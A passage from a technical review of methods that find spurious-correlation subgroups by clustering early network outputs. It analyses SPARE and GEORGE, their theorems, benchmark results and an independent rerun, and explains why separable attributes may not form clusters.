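$$\frac{\eta t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

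To find out what the model has learned about water, take the inner product of this sum with $v_s$. Because the vectors are orthogonal, an image without water contributes nothing except noise. Each waterbird on water adds $\lVert v_s\rVert^2$, and each landbird on water subtracts the same amount. Theorem 4.1 is the precise version of this count. Early in training, up to small error terms, the outputs for a core vector alone and for a spurious vector alone are

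$$f(v_c)=\frac{2\eta\zeta^2 c\,t}{d}\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n},\qquad f(v_s)=\frac{2\eta\zeta^2 c\,t}{d}\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $n_c$ is the size of class $c$, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of its examples with spurious feature $s$, $n_{c',s}$ is the number in the other class, and $\zeta$ is the average slope of the activation function at the start of training. The influence of the spurious feature therefore grows with its squared length and with the difference in group sizes.

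In Waterbirds, water appears behind 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, a difference of 873, or 0.18 of the 4,795 images. Land appears behind 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, a difference of 3,442, or 0.72 of the images. Waterbirds make up 0.23 of the data. If the core and spurious vectors all had length one, a waterbird on water would score $0.23+0.18=0.41$, in units of $2\eta\zeta^2t/d$ and leaving out the constant term. A waterbird on land would score $0.23-0.72=-0.49$, so the network would classify it as a landbird.

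### When the groups separate

Images of the same class share a core vector, so the core feature cancels out when one compares their scores. In the Waterbirds example, the two groups of waterbirds differ by 0.90 only because of the background. Corollary 4.2 turns this into a statement about groups in general. Suppose that each majority group has at least $K$ examples and each minority group at most $k$. For nearly all examples of class $+1$, again up to small errors,

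$$f(x)\ge \frac{2\eta\zeta^2t}{d}\left(\frac{\lVert v_s\rVert^2(K-k)}{n}+\varepsilon\right)+\rho\quad\text{(majority)}$$

$$f(x)\le \frac{2\eta\zeta^2t}{d}\left(-\frac{\lVert v_s\rVert^2(K-k)}{n}+\varepsilon\right)+\rho\quad\text{(minority)}$$

The term $\rho$ is the same for the whole class, and $\varepsilon$ is the random effect of the input noise. The bound for the minority applies if its spurious feature is the majority feature in the other class, as with waterbirds on land. A background that is rare in both classes, such as snow, would add almost nothing to the output, so the bird's output would fall halfway between those of the two groups.

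The factor in front of the brackets multiplies both the gap and the noise, so further training in this phase spreads the outputs out without making the groups easier to tell apart. For the groups to be separable, the gap has to be large compared with the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$. Yang and colleagues also give a formula for this standard deviation, which includes noise along the core vectors as well as the spurious ones.

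For example, suppose two classes are equally large, 95% of the examples in each follow the correlation, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 times the length of each feature. If the spurious vector is as long as the core vector, the groups are about 2.2 standard deviations apart. If it is half as long, the distance falls to about 0.9 standard deviations, and the groups mostly overlap. Even the larger gap may be too small for k-means, which tends to split a large majority in half when the minority is only 5% of the class. The corollary shows that the output contains information about the groups, but not that a clustering algorithm will recover them.

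### When the network ignores the core feature

Theorem 4.3 describes a later moment, around the time when the linear model has converged. The decisive quantity is now a noise-to-signal ratio, the standard deviation of the noise along a feature divided by the feature's length. Call it $R_s=\sigma_s/\lVert v_s\rVert$ for the spurious feature and $R_c=\sigma_c/\lVert v_c\rVert$ for the core feature. If the classes are balanced and the minority groups make up a vanishing share of the data, then for an example in a majority group

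$$|f(v_c)|\le \frac{\sqrt2\,R_s}{R_c}+\text{small terms}$$

The target output is $+1$ or $-1$. If the spurious feature is one-tenth as noisy as the core feature, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 of that output.

A model that uses only the spurious feature gets every majority example right on average. Its remaining loss comes from noise and is at most $R_s^2$, so the best linear model's loss is also at most $R_s^2$. Relying on the core feature for an amount $a$ of the output adds noise that increases the loss by $a^2R_c^2/2$. Therefore $a^2R_c^2/2\le R_s^2$, which rearranges to the bound.

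The bound is loose. If there are no minority groups, minimising the loss directly gives core and spurious contributions in the ratio $R_s^2:R_c^2$. A core feature twice as noisy as the spurious one would then supply less than a fifth of the output, but the theorem only guarantees less than 0.71. If the two features are equally noisy, the bound exceeds one and doesn't limit the core feature's share.

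Either result can justify clustering the outputs. Yang and colleagues expect the groups to separate in the first steps of training if the spurious feature is strongly correlated with the label and longer than the core feature, and later if it is less noisy than the core feature. After that, the majority's loss is small, so training does little to undo the network's reliance on the spurious feature, and the network tends to memorise the few minority examples instead.

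Experiments on real networks are consistent with this. In a small convolutional network trained on Colored MNIST, colour almost completely determined the output for the majority during the first two epochs. On Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues found that the network's output changed little when they fed it only the background of an image, but a lot when they fed it only the bird.

### The assumptions, and which ones entanglement breaks

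The results rest on a long list of conditions. Some concern the network and the training, and others describe the attribute itself.

| Assumption | Results that use it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each input is a core vector plus one spurious vector plus noise | All | The attribute is visible only in a combination of inputs, or an image has several spurious attributes |
| All core and spurious vectors are orthogonal | All | The attribute shares directions with the class feature |
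| The noise is Gaussian and alike in all groups | All | Nuisance variation has structure of its own, such as bird species |
| Inputs have length about $\sqrt d$, are nearly orthogonal to each other, and have no dominant direction | All | The attribute fills much of the image |
| The network has two layers, is wide enough, sees enough examples and has a standard activation function | All | Deep networks; datasets with fewer examples than input dimensions |
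| Training is gradient descent on squared error with a small learning rate, from a random start with zero output | All | Pretrained networks; other losses |
| The linear approximation also holds for a core or spurious vector on its own | Theorems 4.1 and 4.3 | The attribute has no vector of its own |
| Majority groups are much larger than minority groups, and a minority's attribute is the majority's in another class | Corollary 4.2 | The correlation is weak, or the attribute value is rare everywhere |
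| Classes are balanced and minorities are a vanishing share | Theorem 4.3 | CelebA and Waterbirds, where one class is much larger |
| $R_s$ is much smaller than $R_c$ | The conclusion of Theorem 4.3 | The attribute looks more varied than the class feature |

An entangled attribute can break the first three assumptions, as well as the ones about lone vectors and noise ratios. Yang and colleagues present orthogonality as an assumption made without loss of generality, but Theorem 4.1 depends on it. Without orthogonality, images that lack the spurious feature also contribute to the sum behind the theorem, because part of their core vector points in the spurious feature's direction, and the sum no longer separates neatly into group counts. An attribute such as the match between two parts of an image may have no vector at all, in which case the model doesn't describe it. Even when the theorem about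 the average output holds, structured nuisance variation can give k-means a better split than the one by group.

The condition on the inputs is also more restrictive than it looks. It limits how much the data may vary along any one direction, however large $d$ is, while the total squared length of an input is about $d$. If half of all images share a spurious vector, that vector can therefore hold only a tiny fraction of an image's squared length. A small coloured patch might meet the condition, but a stretch of sea that fills most of a photograph probably doesn't.

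Some assumptions fail on the benchmarks for reasons unrelated to the attribute. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, far fewer than the theory requires for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 input values each. Colored MNIST, with 50,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, satisfies that condition. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Yang and colleagues also start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The theorems therefore motivate SPARE on those two datasets, but whether it works there has to be tested by experiment.

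### The algorithm

SPARE goes through five steps.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, run k-means on the network's outputs for all training examples. Yang and colleagues report that the choice of clustering algorithm matters little.
3. Choose the number of clusters by silhouette analysis.
4. Give each example in a cluster of size $N$ the weight $1/N$, raise the weight to a power $\lambda$, and rescale the weights to get sampling probabilities.
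5. Train for the usual number of epochs on batches drawn with these probabilities.

SPARE keeps the training set the same size, so it takes about as much computation as ordinary training (ERM). On Waterbirds, ERM took 72 minutes and SPARE took 76, with clustering taking less than a tenth of a second. By Yang and colleagues' count, GEORGE takes twice as much computation as ERM because it trains two networks to the end.

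The power $\lambda$ strongly affects the result. A cluster of size $N$ has a total weight proportional to $N^{1-\lambda}$, so $\lambda=1$ gives all clusters equal weight, and larger powers give smaller clusters more. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 waterbirds are on land, and 45 of those 50 are in a cluster of 200. Waterbirds on land make up 11.6% of the draws at $\lambda=1$, about 18% at $\lambda=2$, and about 21% at $\lambda=3$, close to the ceiling of 22.5%, which is the cluster's precision.

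Yang and colleagues set the power $\lambda$ to 1 for classes with a silhouette score of at least 0.9, and to 2 or 3 otherwise. They describe this as requiring no further tuning, but the rule doesn't determine whether to use 2 or 3. They used 3 for both classes of Waterbirds, which scored 0.89 and 0.76, and 2 for both classes of UrbanCars, which scored 0.85 and 0.87.

SPARE's small clusters on Waterbirds probably contained many majority-group images as well as minority ones, because $\lambda=3$ worked well there. If each class had split perfectly into its two groups, more than 99% of the images sampled from each class with this setting would have come from the minority group, and the correlation between bird and background would have reversed.

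### Results on the benchmarks

The table gives worst-group accuracy as Yang and colleagues report it. Their SPARE results are averages over three runs.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| GEORGE | 76.4% | 76.2% | 54.9% |
| SPARE | 83.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| Resampling with true groups | 82.2% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% |

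SPARE outperformed GEORGE by about 7 points on Colored MNIST, 15 on Waterbirds and 35 on CelebA. SPARE's average accuracy was about one point lower than ERM's on Waterbirds, at 96.2%, and about four points lower on CelebA, at 91.1%. It also did better on UrbanCars, which has two spurious attributes.

Colored MNIST is close to the case that the theory describes. Colour is a simple, nearly noise-free property, and the outputs formed tight clusters, with silhouette scores between 0.98 and 1.00. The result on CelebA is more surprising, given that GEORGE's best cluster for blond men consisted mostly of women. Yang and colleagues compared the clusters with the dataset's other facial attributes using Cramér's V, a measure of association between two categorical variables. SPARE's clusters were associated mainly with gender, while the groups inferred by two competing methods were associated mainly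 with hair colour, which is the label.

On CelebA, however, SPARE clustered the embedding rather than the outputs, because Yang and colleagues found that this improved worst-group accuracy most. They suspect that more dimensions help on a more complex dataset. The CelebA result is therefore evidence for clustering early, but not for the theorems' claim about outputs. Their choice of what to cluster also required group labels, since worst-group accuracy can't be measured without them.

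The choice of clustering epoch also depended on group labels. For the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues clustered the validation set and picked the epoch with the highest minimum recall over its labelled groups. They chose epoch 2 for Colored MNIST and Waterbirds and epoch 1 for CelebA. They used the labels only to choose between the first two epochs, while other methods search a much wider range. Still, GEORGE chose its final network without any group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) points this out and, like many comparisons, takes GEORGE's results from the original paper instead of retraining it.

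The GEORGE row in the table has a similar history. Yang and colleagues took the Colored MNIST result from an earlier benchmark. The 76.2% for Waterbirds matches what Sohoni and colleagues reported without group labels, but the 54.9% for CelebA matches what they got when they used the true validation groups to decide when to stop training. GEORGE reached 83.8% on Waterbirds when the stopping point was chosen that way, which would cut SPARE's lead there from 15 points to about 8.

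SPARE also beats group DRO with true group labels on all three datasets. More accurate clustering can't explain this, because the true labels already identify the groups exactly. Yang and colleagues suggest that inferred groups can be more informative than labelled ones. Differences in tuning could also explain the gap. Sagawa and colleagues got 91.4% on Waterbirds with a carefully tuned group DRO, almost the same as SPARE's 91.6%.

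### The same clusters with three retraining methods

To separate the effect of the clusters from that of the retraining, Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's clusters with SPARE's own sampling, group DRO, and the upsampling step of JTT ("just train twice"). JTT normally trains on many copies of each example that an early network misclassifies. The figures match those for Waterbirds.

| Retraining on SPARE's clusters | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
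|---|---|---|
| JTT's upsampling | 86.2% | 92.0% |
| Group DRO | 87.6% | 89.4% |
| SPARE's sampling | 91.6% | 96.2% |

Group DRO reaches 87.6% with SPARE's clusters and 76.2% with GEORGE's. Yang and colleagues note that group DRO and upsampling need tuning on group-labelled validation data, so the fairer figure for GEORGE is 83.8%. With that figure, the clusters and the sampling each contribute about 4 points to the gap between the two methods. With 76.2%, the clusters would account for about 11 of the 15 points and the sampling for 4.

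The clusters still look good in absolute terms, because group DRO scored only 2.3 points higher with the true labels than with SPARE's clusters. The table also suggests that a good part of SPARE's result doesn't come from finding groups early. Group DRO and SPARE's sampling scored 4 points apart using the same clusters, and SPARE's own setting for $\lambda$ is one of the differences between them.

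### An independent rerun

Yang and colleagues ran the SPARE experiments themselves, so an independent rerun is valuable. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) reimplemented SPARE as a baseline for a different method, which edits images to change suspected spurious attributes. All methods used a pretrained ResNet-50 and the same optimiser, and Alavi evaluated the network from the last epoch.

| Worst-group accuracy in Alavi's setup | Waterbirds | CelebA |
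|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 44.8% |
| SPARE | 76.4% | 45.4% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 86.3% | 87.6% |

SPARE's gain over ERM was about 2 points on Waterbirds and less than 1 on CelebA, compared with 29 and 43 points in the original paper. Alavi reports that the early outputs did not separate the minority groups. With the SPARE paper's optimiser settings, but 20 epochs instead of 50, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 20.6%.

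The rerun doesn't refute the original results. Alavi did no hyperparameter search for SPARE and reimplemented it, saying no code was available, although the SPARE paper links to a repository. Alavi also discloses that AI coding assistants helped implement the baselines. But group DRO worked well in this setup without special treatment, and SPARE did not.

One possible reason is that "two epochs" is a poor measure of training progress. At the published batch sizes, two epochs are about 75 updates on Waterbirds and about 3,100 on Colored MNIST, and the learning rate is ten times higher on Colored MNIST. In Theorem 4.1, the learned part of the output grows with the learning rate times the number of steps. The theory assumes that the network's output starts at exactly zero, but a pretrained network with a new, random last layer starts with random outputs. With a different optimiser, the part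 of the output that reflects the background may still be smaller than this initial randomness at the time of clustering. If so, SPARE's clustering epoch has to be chosen for each setup, and the published method for choosing it uses group labels.

### Restricted ImageNet

Yang and colleagues also applied SPARE to Restricted ImageNet, a dataset without known spurious attributes that groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, frog and insect. They trained a ResNet-50 on it from scratch and inspected the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. The network was misclassifying many frogs as insects. At epoch 8, one of the two insect clusters showed insects on green leaves, and heat maps of the pixels that most influenced the prediction confirmed that the network relied on the leaves. It still relied on them at the end of training.

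Yang and colleagues then labelled the backgrounds of all insect and frog images by hand, so that they could measure the effect of retraining.

| Method | Recall for minority examples | Insect minority accuracy | Frog minority accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 91.7% | 80.8% | 96.0% |
| GEORGE | 85.4% | 89.4% | 80.8% | 94.8% |
| JTT | 82.6% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| SPARE | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 95.4% |

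SPARE was the only one of the three methods to improve both minority groups over ERM, but the gain for frogs may come from very few images. The paper's frog accuracies are 69.2% (another method), 80.8% (ERM) and 92.3% (SPARE), which match 18, 21 and 24 correct out of 26. If the test group had 26 images, the 11.5-point improvement is three more images classified correctly.

The clusters resemble a split between examples the network had learned and examples it had not. At epoch 8, the network classified 99% to 100% of one cluster correctly in every class, while its accuracy on the other cluster ranged from 9% for cats to 64% for dogs. Yang and colleagues interpret the well-classified cluster as the images with the spurious feature, which the network learns first. The pictures support this for insects, but in the other classes a cluster of easy images with no shared spurious feature would give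 the same accuracies.

Among the insects, the poorly classified cluster held 7,026 of 26,000 images, so weighting by inverse cluster size gave these images more influence. Among the frogs, the poorly classified cluster was the larger one, with 2,322 of 3,900 images, so the same weighting gave them slightly less influence than before. The frogs therefore probably benefited from the change in the insect class, where leaves became weaker evidence for an insect.

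The recall figures also need some caution, because Yang and colleagues learned about the green leaves from SPARE's clusters before they labelled the backgrounds. They therefore labelled the groups that they had already seen in those clusters. A method that split the insects by some other harmful attribute would have had low recall. Yang and colleagues also had no labelled groups to guide the choice of epoch here, so they chose it by the final network's average test accuracy. They found that SPARE's results were not sensitive to the choice.

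## Why a linearly separable attribute need not form a cluster

Sohoni et al. and Yang et al. both describe the groups within a class as "separable", a word that can refer to three different properties of an embedding.

- **Readable attribute.** A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the embedding to predict the attribute, gets the attribute right on new images.
- **Density gap.** The images of a class form dense regions with a sparser region between them, and each dense region contains one value of the attribute.
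- **Inspected direction.** The attribute varies along the direction that the method looks at. GEORGE's loss component is a single number per image, so its clusters can only reflect what that number reflects.

A linear probe is trained on attribute labels, while a clustering algorithm uses only the positions of the points. The probe can therefore predict an attribute perfectly even when the clusters carry no information about it.

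### A readable attribute without a gap

Suppose the waterbirds form a single round Gaussian cloud in the embedding, and the sign of the first coordinate gives the background, positive for water and negative for land. A probe that uses the first coordinate always identifies the background correctly. But the cloud is densest at its centre, which lies on the border between water and land, and it looks the same in every direction. K-means with two centres therefore cuts the cloud in half along a direction set by chance variation in the sample. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the two halves match the two backgrounds on an average of only about 50.6% of images.

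A method that looks along the right direction can work even if no gap separates the rare group from the rest of the class. Suppose instead that the waterbirds on land are the 5% of waterbird images with the largest first coordinate, and that k-means clusters this coordinate alone. With two centres, k-means cuts at the mean, so the cluster with the rare images contains half of the class and its precision is only 10%. Weighting by inverse cluster size changes nothing because the clusters are equally large. With five centres, the outermost cluster contains about 11% of the class, including all the rare images, so precision rises to about 47%. This may be why GEORGE's clusters on Waterbirds had high recall and low precision.

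A linear probe's accuracy shows that an attribute is readable only if it is measured on new images. In 2,048 dimensions, a hyperplane can divide up to 2,049 points in general position in any way. Waterbirds has only 1,113 training images of waterbirds, so a probe could fit any labelling of them perfectly, even a random one.

### How far apart two groups must be

Sex can often be predicted from height, yet the combined distribution of men's and women's heights has a single peak, although textbooks often use it as an example of a distribution with two. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) examined survey data on Americans in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. A cut-off halfway between these averages would identify a person's sex correctly about 82% of the time.

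When two equally common groups have normal distributions with the same standard deviation, their combined distribution has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. The result goes back to 1904, and Schilling and colleagues give a short proof. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. If the midpoint between the means is more than one standard deviation from each, both curves bend upwards there and so does their sum, which makes the midpoint a valley. If it is closer, both bend downwards and the midpoint is a peak.

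Rare groups have to be further away. Put the majority at 0 and a minority with share $p$ at $\delta$, measured in standard deviations. The slope of the combined density is zero wherever

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{x}{\delta-x}\,e^{\delta^2/2-\delta x}$$

The right-hand side rises from zero at $x=0$ to infinity at $x=\delta$. If it rises all the way, the equation has one solution, and the density has one peak. Differentiating its logarithm shows that it falls only where $x(\delta-x)>1$, which requires $\delta>2$. It then stops falling at $x_+=(\delta+\sqrt{\delta^2-4})/2$, and the minority has a peak of its own only if

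$$\frac{p}{1-p}>x_+^2\,e^{-\delta\sqrt{\delta^2-4}/2}$$

The table gives the separation at which this happens, and how often a cut halfway between the means would be right about each group.

| Minority's share of the class | Separation needed for two peaks | Accuracy of the halfway cut on each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 standard deviations | 84% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 91% |
| 5%, like waterbirds on land | 3.6 | 96% |
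| 1.2%, like the 8s in U-MNIST | 4.0 | 98% |

So a linear probe could identify the background of 96% of the waterbirds in each group while the embedding still had a single peak. In the earlier illustration of SPARE's theory, the two groups were 2.2 standard deviations apart. That is enough to produce two peaks if the groups are equally common, but far too little if one group makes up only 5% of the total.

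A second peak may also be too faint to notice. According to Schilling and colleagues, two equally common groups must be about three standard deviations apart to produce a dip of 36% between their peaks. If one group makes up only 5% of the data and the groups are four standard deviations apart, the valley is only about 19% lower than the smaller group's peak. In a class of 1,000 images, a slice half a standard deviation wide would contain about 8 images in the valley and 10 at the peak, and chance could easily produce or hide that difference. Data can also seem to have two peaks without containing two groups. In a 1914 photograph, 175 students lined up by height seem to form two peaks, although all of them were men.

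Ray and Lindsay (2005) proved in *The Topography of Multivariate Normal Mixtures* that the condition also holds in any number of dimensions if the two groups have the same covariance, meaning the same spread in every direction. The separation $\delta$ is then the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance between the means relative to the spread within each group. Small differences in many directions can add up. If the groups differ by one standard deviation along each of ten independent directions, they are $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ apart, which is enough for two peaks if the groups are equally common but not if one of them makes up 5% of the data.

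According to a table by Schilling and colleagues, a group that makes up 30% of the data and has half the standard deviation of the other group forms its own peak when the means are only about 1.4 times the larger standard deviation apart. A minority of nearly identical images is therefore easier to spot than the table above suggests.

The number of peaks can also exceed the number of groups. Ray and Lindsay construct two elongated clouds at right angles, each with half of the data, whose combined density has three peaks. The third peak lies where the clouds cross, so a method that looks for peaks would find a false group containing images from both. On real data, they fitted three normal distributions to measurements of Egyptian skulls from three periods and found only one peak, while the same procedure gave three peaks for three species of iris.

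### Gaps that no straight cut can follow

An attribute can also have a clear gap between its groups without being linearly separable. Suppose one group fills a disc of radius 1 and the other lies on a ring of radius 3 around it. The space between them is empty, but any straight line that keeps the whole disc on one side also leaves part of the ring there. If the groups are equally common and the points in each are spread evenly, the best straight line classifies about 70% of points correctly.

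K-means with two centres can't separate the disc from the ring, because its clusters always meet along a straight line, so it cuts both shapes in half. With six centres, it can put one in the disc and five around the ring, so that every cluster is pure. A Gaussian mixture needs only two components, a narrow one for the disc and a wide one for the ring. If each component has the spread of its own group, the boundary between them is a circle of radius 1.2, which lies in the empty space between the shapes. Single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly joins the two clusters whose nearest members are closest, also finds both shapes, since neighbours on the ring are much closer to each other than to the disc.

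GEORGE's silhouette score counts against the correct clustering here. Points on the ring are about 3.8 units from each other on average but only about 3.0 from points in the disc, so their silhouette scores are negative even when the clusters match the groups exactly.

With exclusive-or, the images form clusters but the attribute isn't linearly separable. Take two properties that each have the value −1 or +1, and let the attribute be whether they match. The images form four clusters at the corners of a square, and each value of the attribute occupies two opposite corners. A linear score has the same total over both pairs of opposite corners, so it can't be positive on one pair and negative on the other. The best straight cut gets three of the four corners right, or 75%.

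K-means with four centres easily finds the four corners, but their positions don't show which corners share an attribute value. Four corners can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and only one of these matches the attribute. Corners with the same attribute value are 2.83 units apart, while neighbouring corners are only 2 units apart. With two clusters, both k-means and a Gaussian mixture therefore group neighbouring corners, so each cluster contains both values of the attribute.

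Retraining may not require knowing which clusters belong together. Suppose 95% of a class has matching properties, split evenly over two corners, and the other 5% is split over the other two. Giving the four clusters equal weight raises the mismatched images' share from 5% to 50%, as the correct pairing would. To name the attribute, however, someone would have to look at the images and notice what opposite corners have in common. The number of clusters also doubles with each added property, so ten properties would give 1,024 clusters, nearly as many as there are waterbirds in Waterbirds.

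The table summarises these cases for two equally common groups.

| Arrangement | Best straight cut | K-means | Gaussian mixture | Single linkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round cloud, attribute given by the side of a plane | 100% | Halves in an arbitrary direction | One component fits everything | One cluster |
| Two round clouds, six standard deviations apart | 99.9% | Finds both | Finds both | Finds both, unless stray points bridge the gap |
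| Disc inside a ring | 70% | Two centres halve both shapes, six give pure pieces | Two components find both | Finds both |
| Four corners, attribute given by whether two properties match | 75% | Two centres pair neighbours, four find every corner | Same as k-means | Four clusters, with neighbours joined first |

These results are for two dimensions, and single linkage in particular gets much worse as dimensions are added. In a round Gaussian cloud with 2,048 dimensions and a standard deviation of one, two random points are about 64 units apart, give or take one. If two such clouds are four standard deviations apart, points from different clouds are on average only about 0.12 units further apart than points from the same cloud, so the nearest neighbours of a rare image would mostly be common images. Reducing the embedding to a few dimensions before clustering, as GEORGE does, can restore the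 contrast between these distances, but only if the reduction keeps the attribute.

### Exclusive-or with the label

In Waterbirds, majority status is the exclusive-or of the label and the background, because it depends on whether the two match. If bird and background each had their own direction in the embedding, the two majority groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, would sit at opposite corners of a square. No straight cut through the whole dataset could separate them from the minority groups. Clustering inside each class removes this kind of exclusive-or, because the label is fixed and majority status then depends only on the background.

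Once the data are split by class, the label is constant, so "the background matches the bird" means "water" among waterbirds and "land" among landbirds. Each class has two groups at neighbouring corners. A straight cut can separate them, and k-means with two centres can find them if they are far enough apart. If $a=y\cdot u$, with all three equal to −1 or +1, then $a$ equals $u$ in one class and $-u$ in the other.

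Splitting the data by class doesn't help if the attribute is an exclusive-or of two properties and neither is the label. In UrbanCars, whether the background matches the object beside the car is still an exclusive-or within each class, and two clusters would pick up at most one of the two properties.

### What an accuracy gap guarantees

Sohoni and colleagues justify clustering in GEORGE by arguing that an accuracy gap between two groups implies some separation in the embedding. They don't state a general bound, but one follows directly from the definition of total variation distance (TV) as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same region $B$.

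Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the distributions of two groups of the same class in the embedding, and let $A$ be the region where the network predicts that class. The accuracy on each group is the probability that an image from it falls in $A$. Therefore

$$|\text{acc}_1-\text{acc}_2|=|P_1(A)-P_2(A)|\le \sup_B|P_1(B)-P_2(B)|=\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)$$

An accuracy gap of 30 points, such as 90% on one group and 60% on the other, means that the total variation distance between the groups' embeddings is at least 0.3. If the groups are equally common, some rule can assign images to the right group at least 65% of the time. One such rule puts the images the network classified correctly in the first group and the rest in the second, which is right for 90% of the first group and 40% of the second.

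In a task with two classes, $A$ is everything on one side of the decision boundary, so the loss component alone determines whether an image is in $A$. The bound therefore also holds for the distributions of the loss component. This is the strongest argument for GEORGE's choice of direction, because any group on which the network does worse must differ from the others along that direction.

Two groups can have different distributions without a gap in density between them, though. Suppose the loss component is normal with a standard deviation of one in both groups. Accuracies of 90% and 60% put the means 1.28 and 0.25 units on the correct side of the boundary. Because the means are only 1.03 apart, the class has a single peak whatever the sizes of the groups. For normal distributions with equal spread, the accuracy gap can be at most $2\Phi(\delta/2)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal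 distribution and $\delta$ is the distance between the means in standard deviations. At the separations where a second peak appears, this bound is 68 points for equally common groups and 93 points for a minority of 5%, so only a larger accuracy gap would prove that there are two peaks.

Without the assumption of normality, even an accuracy gap of 100 points does not tell us anything about density. The decision boundary could run straight through the round cloud from the earlier example, with every image of one group on the correct side and every image of the other on the wrong side. Sohoni and colleagues observe that in such an extreme case the boundary separates the groups perfectly, whatever their proportions. But a clustering algorithm isn't given the boundary. If the misclassified group is the outermost 5% of the cloud, k-means with two centres still cuts through the middle.

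The bound also works in only one direction. Two groups can be far apart in the embedding and have the same accuracy, for instance if they lie side by side along the decision boundary. The loss component can't distinguish them, but missing them matters less because the network does equally well on both. A problem could still arise on new data if the groups move relative to the boundary.

### Attributes that are non-linear in the input

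SPARE relies on the network amplifying the spurious feature early in training, and Theorem 4.1 of Yang and colleagues predicts this amplification only if the attribute corresponds to a direction in the input space.

Early in training, the network follows a linear model whose weights are proportional to the average of $y_i x_i$. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and a property $u_1$ appears in the input as +1 or −1 along one direction and agrees with the label 95% of the time. The average of $y\,u_1$ is then $0.95-0.05=0.9$, so the weight along this direction grows with every step.

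Now suppose that the spurious attribute is the exclusive-or of two such properties, $a=u_1u_2$, and that $a$ rather than $u_1$ agrees with the label 95% of the time. For either value of $a$, half the images have $u_1=+1$ and half have $u_1=-1$, so the averages of $y\,u_1$ and $y\,u_2$ are both zero. Apart from sampling noise, the linear model learns nothing about the attribute, although the attribute predicts the label as well as before. Training for longer doesn't help while the linear approximation holds, because these averages contribute zero to every update.

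Treating each of the four combinations as a separate spurious feature with its own vector does not make the theorem apply. The theorem assumes that all such vectors are orthogonal, but the vectors of the two matching combinations, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, point in opposite directions, so their contributions cancel. If the four vectors were orthogonal, for example because each combination was a coloured patch in a different corner of the image, the attribute would be linear in the input and the theorem would apply.

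The ring gives nearly the same result because it has the same centre as the disc. The linear approximation proved by Hu and colleagues includes a term for the input's length, and points on the ring are further from the centre, but the effect is tiny in a realistic image. If each of the roughly 150,000 input values of a Waterbirds image contributes about one unit of squared length, moving from the disc to the ring changes the total squared length by less than 0.01%.

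A network can learn non-linear attributes later, once it stops behaving like a linear model. SPARE's theorems do not cover that phase, and clustering after one or two epochs may be too early. But with longer training, the network starts to memorise the minority examples. Clustering a fully trained network, as GEORGE does, gives non-linear attributes more time to develop a direction in the embedding, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

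Pretraining complicates the comparison because clustering depends on whether the attribute is linear in the network's existing features, which may differ greatly from the pixels. A pretrained ResNet-50 might represent the match between two parts of an image along a single direction from the start. The early outputs could then separate the groups, but the theorems give no reason to expect this.

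## Overlap with the class feature and competition from other variation

Clustering can miss an attribute even when it has its own direction in the embedding. Other variation within the class may give the algorithm a better split, or the attribute's direction may partly coincide with the one that separates the classes. Competition mostly hurts methods that cluster whole embeddings, and overlap mostly hurts methods that cluster the network's output. The two calculations that start this section are illustrations with idealised groups, not published results.

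### Competition for cluster centres

Suppose half of the waterbirds are gulls and half are ducks, and 5% of each kind are on land. In the embedding, land and water lie a distance $d$ apart, and gulls and ducks lie a distance $e$ apart in a perpendicular direction. Images with the same bird and background lie close together. K-means with two centres chooses the split that removes more variance, and splitting a class into parts with shares $p$ and $1-p$ removes $p(1-p)$ times the squared distance between them:

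$$\underbrace{0.05\cdot0.95\,d^2=0.0475\,d^2}_{\text{split by background}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{0.5\cdot0.5\,e^2=0.25\,e^2}_{\text{split by bird}}$$

Clustering splits the class by bird once $e$ exceeds about $0.44d$, so it separates the backgrounds only if they are more than twice as far apart as the birds. When it splits by bird, both clusters contain 5% land images, like the class as a whole, so giving them equal weight leaves the share of land images at 5%. Group DRO doesn't help either unless the network is worse at one kind of bird. The second training run takes as much compute as it would with good clusters but doesn't reduce the network's reliance on the background.

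A third centre helps a lot. K-means can either give all land images one cluster and split the water images into gulls and ducks, or split the whole class by bird and use the third centre for the land images of one kind. The first option leaves $0.0125e^2$ of variance inside the clusters and the second leaves $0.02375d^2$, so the minority gets its own cluster as long as $e$ is below about $1.38d$. The table gives the thresholds for other minority shares.

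| Minority's share of the class | Two centres miss the minority once $e/d$ exceeds | Three centres isolate only half of the minority once $e/d$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 5%, like waterbirds on land | 0.44 | 1.38 |
| 1.2%, like the 8s in U-MNIST | 0.22 | 1.41 |

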